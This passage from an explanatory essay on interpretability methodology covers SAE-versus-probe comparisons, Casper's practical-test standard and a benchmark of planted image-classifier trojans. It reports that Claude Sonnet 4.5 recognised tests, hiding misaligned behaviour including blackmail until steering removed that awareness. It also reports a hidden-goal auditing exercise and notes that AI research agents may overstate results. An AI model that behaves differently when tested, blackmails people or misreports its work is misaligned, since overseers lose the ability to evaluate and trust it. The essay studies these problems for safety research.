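Nanda recommends removing the parts of a complicated method one at a time to see whether performance drops. This exposes unnecessary parts, but it can also make a necessary function look unnecessary if more than one part can perform it, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

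### Strong baselines

A method can pass all of these checks and still be worse than a simpler one. Nanda's standard for steering vectors is beating a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The most thorough comparisons with simpler methods compare SAEs with linear probes.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They trained five standard kinds of classifier on a model's raw activations. They also trained one of these kinds, logistic regression, on 16 or 128 selected components of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), producing "SAE probes". To measure what SAEs add to a researcher's existing tools, they chose the best classifier for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once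 with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and including the SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAEs also gave no meaningful advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled.

Changing the baseline produced the most useful result for anyone designing a comparison. Most of the probes read only the last token of a prompt, but a probe can also pool information from all the tokens.

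| What the probes could read | Tasks on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|
| Last token only, for both | 2.2% |
| All tokens for SAE probes, last token for baselines | 19.6% |
| All tokens or the last token, for both | 8.7% |

If the team had stopped at the second row, pooling would have seemed to give SAEs a large advantage. More than half of that advantage disappeared once the baseline could pool too. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times before they found a strong enough baseline.

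Baselines need as much tuning as the new method because trying more settings raises the best score. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, tried ten settings for each kind of classifier. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the score of each varies across settings with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten settings for one method will beat a single setting of the other by about 1.5 points on average. Choosing settings on validation data removes the part of this advantage due to luck on the test set, but not the part due to better settings.

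Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about probes for harmful requests. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Ordinary linear probes scored about 0.999 on unfamiliar datasets with new jailbreaks. Probes on a single SAE component did worse than linear probes even on the training data. Probes on about 20 components fitted the training data but, contrary to the team's expectations, did worse than linear probes on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The comparison slightly favored the linear probes, because the team had used SAEs to find and remove flaws in the dataset that could have misled those probes. After this and other negative results, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

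Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might fail this test, because breaking activations into the right concepts doesn't guarantee that a classifier using only a few of them will generalize better. He thought the experiment tested whether restricting a classifier in this way helps, which isn't specific to SAEs. Nanda replied that the result was only one of his reasons, alongside failures on other tasks and known defects in SAEs. He added that such a large gap still suggested the SAEs had missed the right concepts. Marks is right that the experiment can't show whether an SAE's components are real, but it does show that someone who wants to detect harmful requests should start with a linear probe.

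Later work hasn't overturned that advice, although linear probes also have limits. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both linear probes and SAEs fail on combinations of concepts missing from the training data. SAEs are still useful for exploration, when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, but even there, Kantamneni and colleagues found the same dataset flaws with ordinary probes as with SAEs, though with more effort. Simple methods have also done well outside classification. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to work at Anthropic on a model's awareness of being tested, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

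### Examples, predictions and numbers of tests

Nanda advises picking case studies at random, and he thinks the write-up should always include some randomly chosen examples, if only in an appendix. But a handful of examples can't support a strong general claim. If ten random examples all fit an explanation, the explanation could still fail on as many as 26% of cases, at 95% confidence.

He also recommends informal preregistration, in which researchers record which claims they made before seeing a result and which they made afterwards. A dated note is enough. This record makes it harder to adjust a claim to fit the data and then present the same data as a test of the claim. It doesn't help when rival explanations make the same prediction, as they did in the shutdown experiment before Rajamanoharan changed the prompt.

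The number of tests also matters, as it did in the salmon study. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For BERT's 12 layers, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to about 0.004. A layer could meet that threshold only if it were compared with at least 239 random networks, and Méloux and colleagues used 20. This correction is too strict when the tests are closely related, as tests on neighboring layers are. It also works only if the researcher counts every analysis, including the abandoned ones.

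### When an AI agent did the research

AI agents can now run whole series of experiments and write up the results, so a researcher may have to judge a finding without seeing any of the work. The write-up may overstate the results. Anyone who relies on an agent's experiments should therefore start from the raw outputs rather than the summary, and rerun the central experiment with independent code. Asking how many variants the agent tried also helps, since an agent can run hundreds of analyses and report the best one.

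Few results need every check in full. Nanda accepts a shallow case, one that could turn out to be wrong, for an unimportant side claim or for something that was already very plausible. Under the hypothetical test from the Bayesian example, a hypothesis that starts at 90% reaches 97% after one positive result, so a second test would add little. A quick check is also enough during exploration, when the only decision is what to try next and a mistake wastes an afternoon. A claim needs more thorough checks once it becomes the main point of a paper or other people start to build on it.

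## Why does Stephen Casper want interpretations tested on practical tasks?

An explanation can pass every check a researcher thinks of and still be wrong, because researchers usually have no known correct explanation to compare it with. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, wrote a 2023 series of blog posts about this problem, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He proposed judging an interpretation by what people can do with it. If it helps an engineer find a hidden fault, or change one behavior without disturbing others, it has passed a test that doesn't depend on how plausible it sounds.

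Casper argued that researchers without a right answer to check against fall back on intuition. They say what a result seems to mean, then publish that hypothesis as a conclusion without testing it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) had already warned that relying on intuition had in some cases caused illusory progress. Adding numbers doesn't necessarily help, because a team that invents its own measure can pick one that makes its method look good. Some teams even score a method on the same quantity they trained it to optimize. Casper admitted to a version of this problem in one of his own papers, which judged ways of grouping neurons only by proxy measures.

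### The dog neuron

Casper gives the example of a neuron in an image classifier. A researcher generates a picture that activates the neuron strongly, and the picture looks like a dog. Calling it a dog neuron at this point is only a guess. The researcher then runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things. The guess could have failed this test, but Casper considers the test too weak, because a neuron that correlates with dogs may be doing something more complicated, like the BERT neuron with several apparent meanings. Finally, the researcher removes the neuron, and the network stops recognizing dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of images, but does everything else as well as before. This last result satisfies Casper because the researcher has used the interpretation to make a specific change.

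This result still doesn't show whether the neuron detects dogs itself or only relays the classification "dog" from earlier layers to the output, because either kind of neuron would pass the test. An engineer who wants to switch off dog recognition can ignore the difference. But someone trying to find out why the network mistakes certain wolves for dogs needs to know, because if the neuron only relays the classification, the mistake would lie in the earlier layers.

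Casper accepts three kinds of practical success: predicting what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs, guiding edits to it, and replacing it with something simpler that does the same job. In each case the method has to compete with techniques that don't use interpretability. In May 2023 he told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that practical applications show more clearly whether the field is making progress, while the value of exploratory work is uncertain until someone applies it. He wanted a mix of the two but thought interpretability researchers concerned with AI safety were putting too much effort into basic understanding.

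### Four papers and twelve trojans

Casper reviewed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, with "interpretability" in its title to show how common weak evaluation was. There were four, and he judged that none had tested its method in a way that would convince an engineer. One team had sped up an image model and said its explanations were obviously better than those of other methods, but Casper couldn't see this from the pictures. Another measured how well its method highlighted the important parts of an input, but compared it only with a random baseline. A third introduced a logical language for asking questions about models, but its only experiments measured how long it took to answer those questions for decision trees.

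Casper chose the papers by a fixed rule, which kept him from picking bad examples, but four is a tiny sample. Even if only half of all interpretability papers failed his standard, four random ones would all fail one time in sixteen. He was also the only judge and already held the view he was arguing for. None of the four was a mechanistic study of a language model, and he acknowledged that the logical language was a theoretical contribution and that its inventors had never presented it as a tool.

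His other evidence is an experiment in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Interpretability usually lacks a ground truth, so Casper, Li and colleagues created one by planting 12 faults, called trojans, in an image classifier. Each trojan was an association between a trigger and a wrong answer, and they planted them by altering a small fraction of the training images. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji, four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork. After training, a fork anywhere in a photograph could make the network answer "cicada".

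The team then tested nine methods that generate images meant to reveal what triggers a given answer. For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best images for each trojan and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best methods did much better than that but averaged under 50%, and none worked on the visual styles. The two methods that visualized neurons inside the network did worse than visualizing the output neuron for the wrong answer. The team also tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. Even with images that contained a trigger patch, most of these tools did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

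Casper and colleagues caution that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find, and that 12 trojans and a multiple-choice format are a narrow basis for calling a tool worthless. The three best methods were one from Casper's own 2021 paper and two new variants, which the team developed after seeing that the older method did best on these same 12 trojans. Casper had identified this problem in other people's work, and a fresh set of trojans would have been a fairer test of the variants. Still, every method was tested on the same triggers, and the team reported that its own methods usually failed. The benchmark also included no method for tracing circuits, so it doesn't show how mechanistic research would have done.

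### The charges against mechanistic research

Casper's case against mechanistic research rests on its published papers, and he makes four complaints.

The first is cherry-picking. A well-known 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues on feature visualization, the technique that produced the dog picture, opens with very clear images. Casper looked at an online collection of such images and found that typical ones were much harder to read. He also asked why anyone needed generated images, since the article used real photographs that activated the same neurons to confirm its interpretations. In a later experiment, photographs helped people predict a neuron's responses better than generated images did. A commenter replied that the article had already explained that several neurons can respond to similar photographs, and that a generated image can show which aspect of the photographs each neuron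 responds to. Casper accepted that the images add something to photographs but thought that a test on a practical task would have made a much stronger case for them.

Casper also objected to toy tasks. The study of how GPT-2 Small completes "John gave a book to" described a procedure that discards any repeated name and outputs the one that remains. Casper tried a passage in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model has to name the person Bob then gives roller skates to. Bob and Charlie both appear twice, so the procedure would answer Alice, but GPT-2 Small correctly answers Charlie. The published circuit therefore explains how the model handles one type of sentence, but not its wider ability. Casper added that finding a circuit that performs a task is less impressive than it sounds, because earlier work had produced working subnetworks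 just by deleting the parameters that didn't help.

His third complaint is that the work doesn't scale, because it depends on experts thinking of the right hypothesis. He told Filan that researchers were getting better at testing hypotheses about a network's mechanisms, but that generating them looked about as hard as getting a computer to write programs from a specification. Filan replied that researchers can see all of the network's weights, which makes the problem more like translating an existing program. Casper agreed this helps but thought translation was hard too. This is now the most outdated of his complaints, since by December 2025 Nanda listed investigations that AI agents carry out for researchers among the field's successes. But an agent that produces more hypotheses also produces more false ones to weed out.

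Casper's last charge is that mechanistic research had produced no competitive tools for engineers. He treated this as separate from whether its explanations were true, and by his account some of the field's best-supported explanations were among its least useful. He wrote that the work on modular addition and a study of how an image model detects curves left little doubt about how those networks worked, and he praised the ablation tests in the study of GPT-2 Small.

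### Ten predictions about a paper

In May 2024, Casper predicted what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would contain. The paper appeared later that month and included the Golden Gate Bridge component. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* preserves his wording. The table paraphrases his predictions and shows how he judged the outcomes.

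| Prediction | Probability | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| People inspect components and find them meaningful | 99% | Yes |
| Edits using hand-picked components | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behavior present in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
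| Showing that the SAE removes abilities absent from its training data | 20% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Training the model to resist disturbances to SAE components | 10% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault absent from the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits, chosen without looking at the components first | 5% | No |

Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, with a score of −0.74. The score is the number of predictions that came true, 3, minus the number his probabilities implied, 3.74. His probabilities for the seven harder items add up to one, and if the items were independent, there was about a one-in-three chance that none would happen, so the score is weak evidence that the paper was disappointing. His better argument is that interpretability researchers had already done the three things Anthropic did, and that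 Anthropic didn't compare any of them with other ways of changing a model. One commenter asked whether the steering examples counted as practical. Casper answered that Anthropic had chosen edits to suit the components it found, whereas a fair test would fix the list of edits first. Others defended the paper for showing that the method worked on a large model at all, which outside researchers couldn't have done.

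The market was about whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten items within a year, and it resolved to no. A yes required at least five of the seven harder items, so researchers could have made considerable progress and still fallen short.

Later in 2024, Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers:

1. Asserting an interpretation without testing it.
2. Testing a prediction that follows from it.
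3. Demonstrating a useful type of task in a toy or hand-picked setting.
4. Doing something useful as well as or better than other methods.
5. Making AI safer on balance, after counting any help the method gives to building more capable systems.

He placed the Golden Gate Bridge model and the discovery of the refusal direction in the third tier. He thought that research had barely reached the fourth, with a 2023 study that extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players, and had not reached the fifth. But he had become more hopeful, and gave a 60% chance that the next big SAE paper from a leading lab would find and fix a harmful behavior competitively. A member of the DeepMind team objected that such a forecast depends on what a lab happens to put in one paper, and suggested using deadlines instead. SAEs then did worse than linear probes in the kind of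 comparisons Casper had asked for, which gave little support to his optimism.

### The DeepMind team changes course

When Nanda explained in December 2025 why his team had given up on complete reverse-engineering, he credited Casper as one of those who had made the case earlier. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active components. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given amount of reconstruction error meant for anything else. The team learned far more when it tried SAEs on practical tasks.

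The team now relies on *proxy tasks*, objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal involving future ones. Success at a good proxy task should make the researcher believe that the larger goal is closer. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail. It still welcomes exploration, but aims to look for a proxy task after about two weeks and usually to move on if it can't find one.

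Nanda's main example comes from Anthropic, which found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

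Researchers also have to interpret success on a practical task. The vector might have contained something that pushed the model toward bad behavior directly, in which case the 8% would be a product of the intervention. Nanda doubts this happened but thinks it's important to check. Lindsey's team also found that some vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, while other vectors did lead to blackmail. The change in behavior alone doesn't show whether the first group removed only the talk about tests or the second group did more than remove awareness.

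A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In a 2025 exercise by Sam Marks and colleagues, one group trained a hidden goal into a language model, and other researchers tried to discover it. As with the trojans, there was a right answer. Nanda counts extracting a hidden goal among the proven uses of SAEs, but he also notes that the researchers had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. A real model with a secret goal might come with no such documents.

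### When usefulness and truth come apart

An explanation can meet Casper's standard and still be false. The unlearning method RMU was useful even though the original account of why it worked was wrong. An engineer may not care about the error until the method fails on a new model and the false account leads them to the wrong fix. A true explanation can also fail the standard, as happens with explanations of how a network does modular addition, because nobody needs a neural network for that task. Practical tests are therefore best for deciding whether a method is worth using. To find out whether an explanation is true, a researcher still needs a prediction that rival explanations don't share. Nanda's version of the standard allows for this, since a project aimed at understanding can use such a prediction as its proxy task.

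Some researchers think it is too early to demand practical usefulness. One commenter on Nanda's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have named the applications of their theories in advance, and that looking only for work that would be useful within ten years would steer people away from deep discoveries. Nanda grants that this might be true, and his team disagrees about how much undirected research to support. He wants some of the field to pursue it but thinks researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. Lindsey's team explores freely and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. Nanda thinks this works partly because the team is often the first to examine a new model, so there is usually something to find.

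Christopher Potts of Stanford objects more to the mood of the field, and thinks interpretability researchers agonize too much over their methods. He makes this complaint in the notes to a song, *Methodological disaster zone*, where he also concedes that an SAE in practice always loses some of the information in the activations it describes. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he wrote that success stories were multiplying while outsiders still responded with anything from skepticism to dismissal. Potts had earlier suggested to Casper that a fine-tuning technique inspired by patching experiments might already belong in the fourth tier. Casper found the point useful but wasn't persuaded, because interpretability had supplied the general idea for the technique rather than a specific finding about a model. Their disagreement over whether that should count is about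 what the research is for. A field can be useful by inspiring good engineering, but the success of the engineering is then poor evidence that any particular explanation was correct.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a different way to combine the two aims, which is to train AI assistants on tasks they can do well only by interpreting another model in a form that people can use. This would build the practical test into the method, though an assistant could still learn to do the task with less understanding than its designers intended.

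### Shared standards

Casper proposed a common set of benchmarks as a remedy for measures that favor the researchers who devised them. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues call for common procedures for checking studies as well. They argue that hospitals or makers of autonomous vehicles can't rely on findings that nobody can certify as valid. They open with the three-paper dispute that began with *A Toy Model of Universality*, where the first two papers' conclusions couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

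They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of a paper at any time, instead of leaving them scattered across forums and private messages. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines, such as running a method on random networks or reporting unfavorable cases. Another system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that people could see which claims are affected when one of them fails. They draw partly on biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum information that a report of a gene-expression experiment must contain.

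This plan has no results yet, and Lan and colleagues say that nobody should trust an audit system until people have refined it in practice. They also warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on BERT shows why a fixed list would go out of date. A guideline written before 2021 might well have told researchers to read the ten sentences that most activate a neuron, and a study that followed it carefully could have been certified even though its interpretation of the neuron was an illusion.
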